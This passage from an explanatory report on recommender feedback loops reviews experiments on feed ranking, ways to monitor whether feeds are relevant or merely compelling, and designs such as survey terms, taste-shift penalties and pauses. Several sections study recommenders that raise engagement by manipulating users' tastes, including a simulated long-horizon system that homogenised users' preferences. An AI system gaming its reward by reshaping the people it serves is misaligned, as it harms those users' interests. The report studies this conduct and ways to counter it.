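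These null results deserve as much weight as the result about sleep reminders. The studies used large samples on real platforms, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out all but small effects. If a loop had been quickly reshaping people's politics through their feeds, changing the feeds for months should have had some visible effect.

The experiments could not capture how ranking affects what people write, as Milli and colleagues point out. Participants had also used the ranked feed for years before the experiments removed it. If it had already influenced which accounts they followed and what they believed, a few months without it might not undo that.

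### Turning it on

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) could test the second possibility because X let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed. In summer 2023, the researchers randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay with it for about seven weeks. Roughly three-quarters of the 4,965 people who finished had been using the ranked feed before the study, so the researchers could measure the effects of both starting and stopping it.

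The table gives the effects in standard deviations, each compared with people who kept their original feed.

| Outcome | Algorithm turned on | Algorithm turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative views on policy and news | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and dislike of the other side | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low well-being | +0.03 | +0.01 |
| Following conservative activists | +0.18 | −0.01 |

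Turning on the algorithm increased engagement, conservative opinions and the following of conservative activists. No other effect was clearly different from zero. Among people who switched to the ranked feed, 25% called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

Differences in the content of the two feeds help explain the change. Posts in the ranked feed had, on average, nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed. The ranked feed contained 58% fewer posts from news organisations, 27% more from political activists, and 22% more from entertainment accounts. Among political posts, it favoured conservative ones.

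People who started using the ranked feed went on to follow more conservative activists, and those who later turned it off kept following those accounts. In a smaller group who shared the contents of their feeds, the share of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feed was 60% higher for people assigned to the algorithm than for people who had stayed off it. This is direct evidence for one part of the loop, in which recommendations lead to actions that change later feeds, even with the algorithm off. Seven weeks is too short to show whether each round strengthens the next.

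The finding also offers a partial explanation for why turning off the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram changed so little. Only about 1,200 participants had started on X's chronological feed, and they had chosen it over the default. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for differences in age, education and similar traits, but people who choose that feed may also respond differently in ways the survey didn't measure. The direction of the political effect is probably specific to X in 2023, since it depends on what the platform promoted and who was posting there.

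Even the effect on engagement may vary. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated a switch to the chronological feed and found that it would raise engagement in about a third of the months examined. The simulation counts people as followers of an account if they reposted it the month before, which is a crude substitute for X's real follower lists. Its finding is therefore a reason to repeat the experiment rather than to doubt the experiment's result.

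Ranking can change how much people dislike their political opponents, even though neither version of X's own feed did. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports an experiment with 1,256 X users. For a week, a browser extension moved posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up some people's feeds and down others'. Seeing more of these posts made people feel colder towards the other party, and seeing fewer made them feel warmer. The experiment targeted one kind of post, whereas switching between X's feeds changes many things at once, and some of their effects may cancel out.

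### Effects on attitudes are not effects on well-being

Evidence about attitudes bears only indirectly on Burr and colleagues' 2018 conjecture, because their loop could run without changing anyone's politics. Effects on behaviour are more relevant. The ranked feeds on Facebook, Instagram and X held people longer or engaged them more than chronological feeds did, and the sleep reminders affected night use even after the campaign ended. But use would increase whether the content was more relevant or more compelling.

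Measuring well-being might help to separate the two, but few of these experiments did so. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on it. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* did find one, but it tested leaving the whole service, including messages from friends, so it can't isolate the effect of the ranking. Broad questions about life satisfaction may also miss the most likely harms of a more compelling feed, such as going to bed an hour later than planned. Luo and colleagues measured the extra minutes people spent on the app after 1 a.m., but not how those people felt about it in the morning.

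## Monitoring that would reveal the loop

A satisfied user and a hooked one can leave identical logs. In the two-self model of Kleinberg and colleagues, q determines how many items a user wants, and p determines how many more she views after that. Swapping the two values changes how much she benefits from a session without changing its length.

Suppose two readers of the news app get a value of 3 from each item they want, and their time is otherwise worth 1 per item. The satisfied reader has q = 0.9 and p = 0.8, so she wants ten items on average and views four more. The hooked reader has q = 0.8 and p = 0.9, so she wants five and views nine more. Both view 14 items on average, but the satisfied reader's net value is 16 and the hooked reader's is 1. Their session lengths also have the same distribution, so the app could not distinguish the two readers by session length, however many sessions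 it recorded.

*(Re)Politicizing Digital Well-Being* (2022) compares the criteria of a 1998 test for internet addiction with the patterns each would leave in engagement data. Some criteria show up partly in the data, but staying longer than intended does not, because a system seldom has data on how long the user meant to stay.

### Asking people, and asking them later

Platforms can use item surveys, which ask a random sample of users about one post or video, to test whether the behaviour that earns reward still matches what people endorse. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on the workshop that Milli and colleagues cited. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used such surveys. A small minority of users produces most likes and complaints, but a random sample also includes people who rarely give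 either.

Ratings of whole sessions could distinguish the two readers. Kleinberg and colleagues derive a formula for how a session's value should change with its length, and it gives these net values for the example.

| Items in the session | Satisfied reader | Hooked reader |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 9.3 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 22.3 | 0.7 |
| 30 | 38.7 | −5.7 |

The satisfied reader's longest sessions are her best, while the hooked reader's get worse after about nine items. A platform could detect this pattern by comparing the same person's ratings of short and long sessions. It could also ask people how long they had wanted to stay and measure the overrun, meaning how far they went past that point (four items for one reader and nine for the other). But a low overrun is a poor target, because someone who has deleted the app has no overrun.

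The timing of the question matters too. Some platforms ask about the last session when the next one begins, which gives people time to regret it. But people who never come back aren't asked, so the answers will look too favourable if the unhappiest users leave.

The wording of a survey question can also mislead. Workshop participants said that people rarely give less than 4 on a five-point scale, and that "worth your time" is a low bar. YouTube has used a scale with one negative option, "not good", and four positive ones that end in "absolutely outstanding". A company can also search for a question that gives the answer it wants, so it should settle the wording before a test starts.

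Many platforms train a model to predict survey answers for posts that nobody has rated, but the actual answers are safer for monitoring. One platform reported a correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions accounted for only about 4% of the variation. These models also often use engagement as an input, which could bring back the error that the survey was meant to catch.

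Questions about life in general are much less sensitive to ranking changes. These changes usually move measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations, and by the usual statistical standards a test needs about 6,300 answers per group to detect an effect of 0.05. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about its shift to "meaningful social interactions" and found no difference in well-being between users with the new ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months. One platform advised that "a narrow scope works". The platform could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers but could hardly raise general well-being.

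### What short tests miss

A holdout is a random group of users whom a company keeps on an older or different version of its system. A long enough holdout captures slow effects that a survey about one post cannot, such as changes in taste and decisions to leave. Twitter started a holdout with a chronological feed in 2016, and a 2022 study found that users in it saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users.

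Most tests are far shorter. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities on how companies extrapolate from short tests to long-term outcomes. A typical task is to use one week of clicks, likes and return visits to predict how a ranking change will affect the number of daily users over six months. Participants largely agreed that long-run effects rarely have the opposite sign to short-run ones. They also found it hard to improve on the simplest forecast, which uses the short-run effect on a measure to predict the long-run effect on the same measure.

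The size of an effect is harder to forecast. On social media, a ranking change takes about a month to reach half its eventual effect on daily users. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, a one-week test would capture about 15% of it.

The best public evidence for short tests comes from Netflix. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared forecasts based on the first 14 days with results over 63 days for 1,098 versions of Netflix's personalisation software. The forecasts and the results led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time, and no change supported by the forecasts turned out to be significantly harmful.

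That figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because about 79% of the two-month results showed no significant effect, so a rule that always predicted "no effect" would have been right that often. The short forecast found 65% of the changes that Netflix would have launched based on two months of data. Of the changes that the forecast would have led Netflix to launch, 79% were also significant improvements over two months. Some agreement is also automatic, because the 63-day average includes the first 14 days. Zhang and colleagues still make a good case for short tests, because a company can run more of them and find more improvements overall.

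The exceptions matter more for compelling content. Sigerson and colleagues list changes to content quality among the cases where the sign is more likely to reverse, along with aggressive charging in games and some pricing tests. Facebook kept a random group of users on a ranking with fewer of the adjustments that push down low-quality posts. Removing the adjustments against clickbait and pages built to carry advertisements made the most difference. After one month, this group was more active than other users by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years it was less active.

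YouTube tested the opposite change by lowering the scores of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of the holdout. Facebook saw a similar reversal when it sent people only the notifications it judged relevant. Time spent fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the control group.

These cases are compatible with the Netflix result, because reversals can be rare among all product tests but common among tests that make a feed more or less compelling. Netflix also followed people for only two months, while Facebook's reversal appeared sometime between one month and two years. Nobody knows how common such reversals are, because companies usually stop tests that go badly and keep only a few running for long.

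Long holdouts can mislead too. Companies keep changing the main version, so after two years the comparison covers hundreds of changes and can't show which ones mattered. The holdout's ranking model may also train on data from everyone else, and users in the holdout see posts that creators wrote for the main feed.

### Why people who return may not be better off

In the Facebook and YouTube tests, people eventually used a worse feed less, so a company can correct some errors by waiting. But waiting isn't enough, because the activity and viewing that these tests measured don't show why people came back.

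Retention doesn't distinguish the satisfied reader, who gains 16 per session, from the hooked reader, who gains 1, because both keep coming back. Real users may also return out of habit or because their friends are there. A feed that drives people away has probably failed them, but high retention doesn't prove that a feed benefits its users.

### Drift in what people see

A platform can also track what its system selects by recording each week how much of the feed shown to a fixed group of users comes from each subject, source and level of quality. It can then check whether the mix narrows or moves towards items that people click on but rate badly. This measures how the system responds to its users, which surveys and retention figures show only indirectly.

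The mix of clips in a feed can also shift for reasons other than what the app learns about a reader, so measuring drift requires a comparison group. Suppose walkout clips rise from 30% to 45% of the commuter's feed over six months that include an election. If they rise from 30% to 40% for similar readers whose profiles the app has frozen, only five of the fifteen percentage points are due to what the app learned about her.

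Cunningham and colleagues warn of another error, which comes from looking only at posts that people saw. Suppose quality and predicted engagement are unrelated among all the posts a system could show. If the system ranks by both, a low-quality post needs a higher engagement prediction to be shown than a high-quality post does. Among the posts users see, those of lower quality will then tend to have higher predicted engagement. Platforms can avoid this error by also recording a random sample of the posts they left out.

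Logs would be more useful if they included the probability of each choice. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026) point out in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* that recommender systems typically choose partly at random. With the probabilities, analysts can treat those choices as small experiments.

### Heavy users and young users

A 1% change across all users may be a 10% change for a tenth of them. Several platforms at the 2024 workshop said they often saw large differences by age, country or frequency of use, though others found such differences rare. Platforms should therefore report survey answers, overruns and drift separately for heavy users and for young users. *PROXIMA* (2026) scores how reliable a short-term measure is and finds the groups of users for whom it fails.

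The groups have to be defined by users' behaviour before the test. If a new feed turns light users into heavy ones, the heavy users at the end will be different sorts of people under the two feeds, and comparing them will mislead. Checking many groups also produces false alarms. At the usual threshold, about one in twenty groups with no real difference will show one by chance. Sigerson and colleagues note that short tests contain too many frequent users, because people who don't open the app during the test never enter it. People who quit before the test because the feed was hard to put down will be missing from every group.

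### Audits from outside

Outsiders cannot run a holdout on a platform without its help, but they can observe parts of the loop.

| Method | What it can detect | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Test accounts | How recommendations respond to a set pattern of viewing | A script has no tastes to change and isn't tempted |
| Browser extensions | What real people see and, with a survey, whether they want it | Volunteers are unusual, and phone apps are mostly out of reach |
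| Donated data | How one person's viewing changed over months or years | The file may list what she watched but not what she could have chosen |

Researchers could combine these methods by replaying donated viewing histories through test accounts and asking the donors to rate what the accounts receive. This would show what the system recommends after a given history and whether the donor wants it. Finding out what the donor would have watched under another ranking would still take an experiment. Legal rights of access to platform data could give outsiders the records they lack.

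### An experiment with four groups

If someone watches more walkout clips than she did two months ago, her tastes may have changed, the model may have learned to pick clips she can't skip, or both. An experiment can separate these causes by varying what people see and what the model learns from it.

Suppose the news app chooses 400,000 readers at random and divides them into four equal groups. For eight weeks, two groups get the ordinary feed and two get a feed that ranks walkout clips higher. Of the two groups that get each feed, the model learns from only one. For the other group, the app freezes readers' profiles as they were on the first day and leaves their responses out of training.

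The app then stops moving the clips up and uses the ordinary ranking formula for everyone, while the frozen profiles stay frozen. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang call this stage a post-period in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015). Because the groups now get the same treatment, any remaining difference must come from the earlier weeks. Google used the method to measure how ads changed people's willingness to click on later ones, and as a result halved the number of ads it showed on phones over two years. In a personalised feed, a post-period alone can't show whether the reader or her profile has changed, so this experiment also needs the frozen groups.

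The table gives invented results, in minutes a day spent on walkout clips during the first week of the post-period.

| Feed in the first eight weeks | Model may not learn | Model may learn |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.0 | 11.0 |
| Changed | 11.5 | 14.5 |

The effects follow by subtraction:

- Change in the user: 11.5 − 10.0 = 1.5
- Change in the user and the model together: 14.5 − 11.0 = 3.5
- Part that depends on the model's learning: 3.5 − 1.5 = 2.0

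All four groups are necessary. Readers with the ordinary feed watched one minute more when the model could learn, only because their profiles were up to date. Without these readers, the only comparison would be between 14.5 and 11.5 minutes, which would overstate the part due to learning as 3.0 minutes. If only tastes had changed, the part due to learning would be zero, and if only the model had changed, the part due to tastes would be zero.

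The 2.0 minutes may include further changes in taste, because a model that learns shows more clips and readers may come to like them. To check, the app could restore the old profiles of some readers in the 14.5-minute group for a week. If they still watch more than 11.5 minutes, their tastes have moved further than those of readers with frozen profiles.

Repeating the measurement every week would show whether the loop reinforces itself. If the combined effect grew from 3.5 to 5 minutes after the app stopped promoting the clips, each round would be strengthening the next. If it shrank, as the effect of the sleep reminders did, the loop would only be prolonging the effect of the original promotion. A platform that expected the clips to do harm could run the experiment by ranking them lower instead of promoting them.

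### How spillover spoils the result

The subtraction works only if what the model learns from one group doesn't affect what it shows the others. But most recommender systems train a shared model on everyone's responses. The model could learn from readers with the changed feed that walkout clips hold attention, and then show more of those clips to readers with the ordinary feed.

Suppose this raises the ordinary group's figure from 11.0 to 12.5 minutes. The combined effect then appears to be 2.0 minutes instead of 3.5, and the part that depends on learning appears to be 0.5 instead of 2.0. The app's developers would conclude that the model hardly mattered, even though the model had spread the effect to the comparison group.

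Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, found signs of such spillover on a large recommender system. The test promoted recent content in some countries and not in others. Among the countries without the promotion, users turned more to recent content where their viewing overlapped more with that of users in countries with it. Shared training would produce this pattern, but it is a correlation between countries, and Brennan and colleagues say that it falls short of rigorous proof.

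There are several remedies, each with a drawback. Training a separate model on each group's data prevents one group's behaviour from affecting the other's model, but each model then has less data and may perform worse. Dividing the catalogue as well leaves each group with fewer items. Assigning whole countries or clusters of similar users to the same version keeps most of the spillover inside a group, though people in different clusters still watch some of the same things. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2023) proposes weighting the training data to correct for the mixing of the groups' data, which requires good estimates of what each version would have recommended.

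The simplest remedy for the four-group experiment is to train the shared model only on readers outside the experiment and let it learn about participants only through their personal profiles. This closes the main leak between groups without giving any group a worse model. But the shared model then can't learn from the changed feed, so the experiment would measure only the personal part of the loop. Measuring the shared part would require training a separate model for each group or assigning whole countries to groups, and no way of dividing users would capture how creators respond.

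### The smallest useful set of measurements

A platform that just wants to know whether its feed is becoming more relevant or more compelling needs only a long holdout, a record of viewing time, and next-day ratings of a random sample of what people watched. The useful measure is how much of the additional viewing people endorse. Average ratings alone aren't enough, because they can fall when people add items that are good but not as good as their favourites.

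In this invented example, readers say the next day whether they were glad to have watched each sampled item.

| | Minutes a day | Share endorsed | Endorsed minutes | Other minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout | 30 | 70% | 21 | 9 |
| Current feed | 40 | 60% | 24 | 16 |

The current feed adds ten minutes of viewing, of which readers endorse three, so most of the gain comes from content that is compelling but not relevant. If readers had endorsed 70% of their viewing on the current feed too, they would have endorsed seven of the ten extra minutes. An engagement report would show the same ten-minute gain in both cases.

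The platform should make the comparison separately for heavy users and young users, and define these groups in advance. People may give flattering answers, so the platform should also offer users a time limit for the next day and check whether people with the current feed are more likely to accept it than people without it.

Ratings of what people watched still don't cover what the feed never showed them. The app should fill a small random share of its slots with items that its ranking would have left out, and ask people to rate those too. Otherwise the commuter could rate every clip she watched without the app learning that she had wanted the summary.

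## Designs that would prevent or weaken the loop

If a platform finds that its feed adds time its users don't endorse spending, it can change the reward, limit what the system gains by changing users, or alter how the feed presents items. Each approach acts on a different part of the loop and can fail in a different way.

### Adding a survey answer to the score

The design closest to current practice keeps the ranking formula and adds a term for the user's predicted answer to a survey question about whether the post was worth their time.

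Suppose the news app records answers from −1 (a waste of time) to 1 (well worth it) and gives them a weight of 0.5:

score = P(open) + 0.5 × predicted answer

| Item | Chance she opens it | Predicted answer | Score without the survey | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Summary | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The summary comes first at any weight above 0.4, but only because the model predicts clearly different survey answers for the two items. A model that predicts the answers poorly will give every item a score close to the average. If it predicted 0.1 for the clip and 0.2 for the summary, the weight would have to exceed 2. Because real predictions of survey answers can be weak, a survey term may need a large weight to change the ranking.

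Cunningham and colleagues report a 15-day test on Facebook in 2020 in which adding predicted answers to a "worth your time" survey question to the ranking of political posts reduced views of misinformation by 12%. Several platforms at their workshop said that at least one of their survey models was correlated with long-term retention, though other survey models were not. Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence on whether survey models correlate with retention.

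Complaints can provide a similar signal. Negative reactions on Facebook are only about 0.5% as common as positive ones, but the company still used signals such as clicks on the "X" that hides a post to predict dislike. When it used these predictions to rank posts, "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3% and viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%.

Platforms also use quality scores, which rate an item without regard to who is viewing it. For example, LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares knowledge or advice, and YouTube predicts whether a video is sensationalist. In the long tests at Facebook and YouTube, such scores reduced viewing at first and raised it later. But a quality score reflects someone else's judgement, so it can lower the ranking of a silly video that the viewer would endorse.

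People can game all of these signals, some more easily than others. A 2019 study cited by Cunningham and colleagues found that some Twitter users reported posts to benefit themselves or a cause. Some platforms now cap the effect of such reports or give users trust scores. Random surveys are harder to manipulate because a campaign can't choose who is asked. Platforms can also reward posts that appeal to people who usually disagree, because an organised group of like-minded users cannot easily fake that appeal. An internal Facebook study in 2020 found that comments with politically diverse support tended to be of much higher quality than those with support from one side.

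### Ranking by the user's values

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues let users state directly what they care about in general, which a survey about one post doesn't reveal. A language model rates from 0 to 6 how strongly each post expresses each of Schwartz's 19 values, and the user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1. A post's score is the weighted sum of its ratings.

If the commuter gives caring a weight of 1 and power a weight of −0.5, a food bank story rated 5 for caring and 0 for power scores 5, and a walkout clip rated 1 for caring and 4 for power scores −1. On 4,562 posts that human annotators also rated, the model's ratings were slightly closer to the consensus than a typical annotator's.

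Two experiments tested whether people could recognise the reranked feeds. In the first, 141 people compared two versions of their own X feed, one in X's order and one ranked by a value they had rated highly. They correctly identified the version ranked by that value 76% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In the second, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. They recognised the resulting feed 73% of the time after moving one slider, but only about 62% of the time after moving several.

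The new order was almost unrelated to X's, but almost any criterion unconnected with engagement would produce the same result. It is therefore weak evidence for Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' conclusion that current rankings don't reflect the values users want to see. The experiments also didn't test whether people were better off with the new feed. A value-ranked feed would promote posts that express caring, whether or not the author means it, so creators could learn to imitate the tone.

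### Separating enrichment from temptation

Putting excellent items first in a feed doesn't help a user who doesn't open them. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025) describes one author's first DVD from Netflix, the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia*. The author returned it unwatched after four months and finally saw the film on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do.

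Their model gives every item two properties. Enrichment, u, is the value a person gets from it, and temptation, v, is its immediate pull. When choosing, she picks the option with the highest value of:

λu + (1 − λ)v

Here λ is the weight she gives to enrichment, between 0 and 1. Her options include whatever she could do instead of using the platform. The aim is to maximise the enrichment she gets, from the platform or elsewhere.

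Suppose λ is 0.25 and the news app can show the commuter the summary, a lively explainer or the walkout clip. Her alternative is either a game on her phone or a novel she has been meaning to finish.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 8 | 2 | 3.50 |
| Explainer | 5 | 6 | 5.75 |
| Walkout clip | 1 | 9 | 7.00 |
| Game | 1 | 6 | 4.75 |
| Novel | 9 | 3 | 4.50 |

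If the alternative is the game and the app shows only the summary, she plays the game and gets 1. If the app shows the explainer, she chooses it over the game and gets 5. If it shows the clip beside the explainer, she gets 1 again, so an extra option can do harm. If the alternative is the novel, the app should show only the summary, because she will skip it and read the novel, which gives her 9.

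Anwar and colleagues estimate the two properties by combining clicks with ratings. They assume that people give more weight to enrichment when they rate an item than when they choose it, because rating takes more thought. This is one answer to Burr and colleagues, who questioned in 2018 whether a system could separate people's goals from their weaknesses by observing behaviour alone. The platform also needs a rough estimate of how enriching people's alternatives are, which it could get from short surveys.

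In simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items, the method gave users more enrichment than ranking by clicks, ratings, enrichment alone or temptation alone. When the platform's items were better for people than the alternatives, ranking by clicks beat ranking by ratings because it kept people away from those alternatives. The method also did best in a test with film ratings from the MovieLens website. That test provides only limited evidence, because the researchers had to simulate the clicks and treated their own fitted model as the truth about users.

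The model suits services where people choose what to watch, but it fits a feed of short posts less well because seeing a post is almost the same as consuming it. It also requires a company to send customers away whenever they have something better to do.

### Asking people while they scroll

Preferences that people set once soon go out of date, and many people never set them. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) presents a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that asks users for their preferences while they watch. Users write what they want to see more of or avoid. The extension occasionally asks whether a video fits one of these preferences, or suggests a new preference when a user dislikes a video.

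If fewer than 6% of recent videos match something the user asked for, the tool searches for such videos and plays and likes them in a background tab, so that YouTube's recommender learns from the simulated behaviour. It can also insert matching videos directly into the feed and remove unwanted ones.

Fifteen people used the extension on their computers for up to five half-hour sessions over ten days. Eight had the full version, and the other seven had a version that let them write preferences on a separate page and press a button to adjust the feed.

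| Average per person | Full version | Separate page |
|---|---|---|
| Times they refined a preference | 11.5 | 0.14 |
| Share of videos they had asked for | 49% | 20% |
| Share of viewing time on those videos | 59% | 21% |

One person with the separate page forgot the system existed. People with the full version also felt more in control of their feeds. They rated their scrolling as more purposeful and their time as better spent, but these differences could be due to chance.

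Some of the increase in requested videos came from the extension inserting them, so the longer viewing times are more informative. Barua and colleagues recruited the participants from a university population through personal connections. The participants mostly wrote preferences about subjects, such as the history of the Beatles, and seldom about pace or compulsive use, so a feed can match every request and still be hard to stop watching.

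### Penalising shifts in taste

A better reward doesn't remove the incentive to change people. Once the commuter has come to like political feuds, she may honestly answer that another one was worth her time. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposes forecasting, before anyone uses a new system, how it would change people's tastes.

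The researchers start from records of what users saw and chose. The records don't include users' tastes, so the researchers assume that people more often pick items they value more. They then train a model to estimate each user's tastes from her history, adjusting it until the estimated tastes would produce the choices she made. To test a new recommender, they let it select items, have the model predict the user's choice, add that choice to her history, and repeat.

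The forecast then needs something to compare with. Carroll and colleagues use two baselines, which they call safe shifts. One is the user's tastes at the start, and the other is how her tastes would move if she saw random recommendations. The distance from a baseline is:

D = Σₜ (uₜ · xₜ − bₜ · xₜ)

Here xₜ is the item she chooses at step t, uₜ represents her tastes under the new recommender, and bₜ her baseline tastes. Each product measures how much she would value the item with those tastes, and the researchers average the result over her possible choices. D is large when she likes the items under the new recommender but would not have liked them with her baseline tastes.

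In training, the recommender earns reward for satisfying all these versions of the user:

reward = uₜ · xₜ + ν₁(u₀ · xₜ) + ν₂(nₜ · xₜ)

The first term is ordinary engagement. In the other two, u₀ is her initial tastes, nₜ is her tastes after random recommendations, and ν₁ and ν₂ are weights. The experiments set these weights so that all three terms counted equally.

This penalty weakens the incentive to shift a user's tastes but does not always remove it. In the earlier example, satisfying the commuter's present tastes got 0.5 clicks per step, while showing feuds got 0.3 for five steps and 0.8 afterwards. Suppose feuds would get 0.35 from her after random recommendations, and her interest in the other items would stay at 0.5 throughout. With the penalty, satisfying her present tastes scores 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5 per step. Showing feuds scores 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.35 = 0.95 at first and 0.8 + 0.3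 + 0.35 = 1.45 later, so shifting her tastes never scores higher, however long the horizon. But if feuds eventually got 0.9 clicks, their later score would be 1.55, and shifting her tastes would score higher overall at a discount factor above about 0.98.

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. The table shows how much users valued the recommended items under each version of their tastes. Small differences in the totals are due to rounding.

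| Recommender | Current tastes | Initial tastes | Tastes after random feed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short horizon, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by shifting nearly all users to the same tastes, and its items would have been worth nothing to users with their original tastes. The penalty largely prevented this. It also reduced engagement by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, though Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight. A company that now uses a short-horizon recommender would lose less engagement, about 8%, by switching to the penalized long-horizon one.

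Those figures come from systems that trained directly on the simulated users, whereas a company would have to train on the learned model. For a penalised recommender trained this way, the model estimated a total of 15.15, close to the true 15.52. For an unpenalised one, it estimated 7.17, more than double the true 3.36. The model still ranked the two correctly, but it was much less accurate for the unpenalised recommender, which needed more scrutiny.

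The simulation was also designed so that a recommender could do better by manipulating users, and those users' tastes varied along only one dimension. Real tastes depend on beliefs, friends and events, so forecasting them would require far more data, preferably from many different recommenders.

### Removing the reward for changing people

Path-specific objectives leave out any reward that the system earns by changing the user, but they don't penalize the change itself. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short path is worth 10 and the long one 1, but a person is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. Under a path-specific objective, the designers calculate the reward as if the person were still on the path, whatever the agent does, so the agent gains nothing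 by pushing and takes the long path.

If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. Similarly, a recommender of this kind could respond if an election made the commuter interested in political feuds, which answers the complaint that a frozen model of the user goes out of date. But the agent also takes the short path after pushing the person in by accident, and a recommender could likewise exploit a taste that its earlier recommendations had created as a side effect.

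Farquhar and colleagues say that the method is safe only if unplanned influence is unlikely to do harm, a condition they call stability. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people are influenced from many directions. But they say the condition could fail if the posts that most interest someone happen to be ones that would radicalise him. The condition failed in their news simulation, where users' tastes kept drifting even though the recommender had no incentive to change them.

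The method also requires an estimate of how people would have changed under some default. No experiment can provide this estimate beyond a single step without further assumptions. The researchers could calculate the estimate in their simulation, where the method added less than 15% to training time.

A shorter horizon is simpler. Carroll and colleagues found that, without a penalty, the short-horizon recommender shifted users' tastes less than the long-horizon one, though it still shifted them. A short horizon can also lead the system to favor misleading headlines. With the penalty, the long horizon did better than the short one, so whether a long horizon helps or harms depends on the system's objective.

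### Is any baseline neutral?

Both methods compare the user with a baseline, and every baseline favours some tastes over others. If most of a catalogue is celebrity gossip, random recommendations will be mostly gossip, and a growing taste for it will count as natural. Using the user's initial tastes as the baseline instead would penalise a system for helping a teenager outgrow his early tastes. Carroll and colleagues accept much of this. Ideally, they would compare users with people who could see everything on offer and choose freely, and they use random recommendations only as an approximation. They also expect their measure to penalise some harmless systems.

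Ashton and Franklin object that only people's preferences about their own preferences can separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones, and this objection applies to every baseline. People may also care how they acquired a taste. Someone might be glad of an interest in chess that grew out of lessons she chose, but resent the same interest if a feed had cultivated it without her consent.

The argument is sound, but it shows only that a baseline can't settle whether a change in a user's tastes is unwelcome. A baseline can still help identify changes to ask about. An app could compare each user's tastes with several baselines and ask her only about the changes that stand out from all of them. It would ask about the commuter's new interest in feuds, and also about another user's new interest in chess. If the chess player said she was pleased with the change, the app would drop the penalty.

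Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system could tell a user it thinks she likes 1970s musicals and ask whether that is right. It could also warn people beforehand, as film ratings do, about material likely to affect them.

If a recommender asks users whether they approve of a change in their tastes and gains from a "yes," it has an incentive to influence the answer, although Ashton and Franklin consider people's preferences about their preferences more stable than ordinary tastes. Asking before the change would help, because later recommendations can't alter an answer already given. But people can't foresee every interest they might come to value, so the app would still have to ask again occasionally.

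### Pauses, caps and defaults

Other designs leave the ranking alone and add negative feedback, so that more use triggers something that slows it down. Burr and colleagues suggested occasionally promoting different opinions to balance a one-sided news feed, and reducing the reward or limiting consumption for people at risk of addiction.

Some evidence suggests that showing people opposing views can harden their beliefs, though researchers dispute how often this happens. Members of minorities may also value a space without hostile critics, and companies have little reason to make their own systems less effective. Pauses and limits avoid the first two problems because they don't depend on anyone's opinions.

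The two-self model of Kleinberg and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much pauses could help. In the earlier example, a user who wanted ten items viewed 15 when the moreishness p was 5/6, and the extra five cancelled her whole gain. Suppose the app pauses after every fifth item, and the pause always breaks the impulse and has no downside for her. She views only about 1.5 extra items on average, because the next pause is never more than four items away. Her net value rises from 0 to about 3.5.

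The platform loses almost a quarter of her viewing but may gain other users. Without pauses, a user whose p is 0.9 would view 19 items and lose 4, so she would stay away. With pauses, she would view about 12 and gain 3.2, so she would come back. Real pauses would have less effect, since people would learn to tap them away. In *Digital Addiction*, time limits that people set for themselves reduced use by 16%.

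An exposure cap limits how often a feed shows the same thing. In the earlier model of growing tastes, interest in item B rose from 0.3 to 39 over 100 showings, but a cap of 20 showings would have stopped it at 0.8. The cap has to cover a whole category, or the app will switch to another outlet's clip of the same walkout. It can also apply only to the users with the most exposure. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Singh and others on a version of YouTube's recommender that reduces unhealthy content for the 5% of users who see the most of it.

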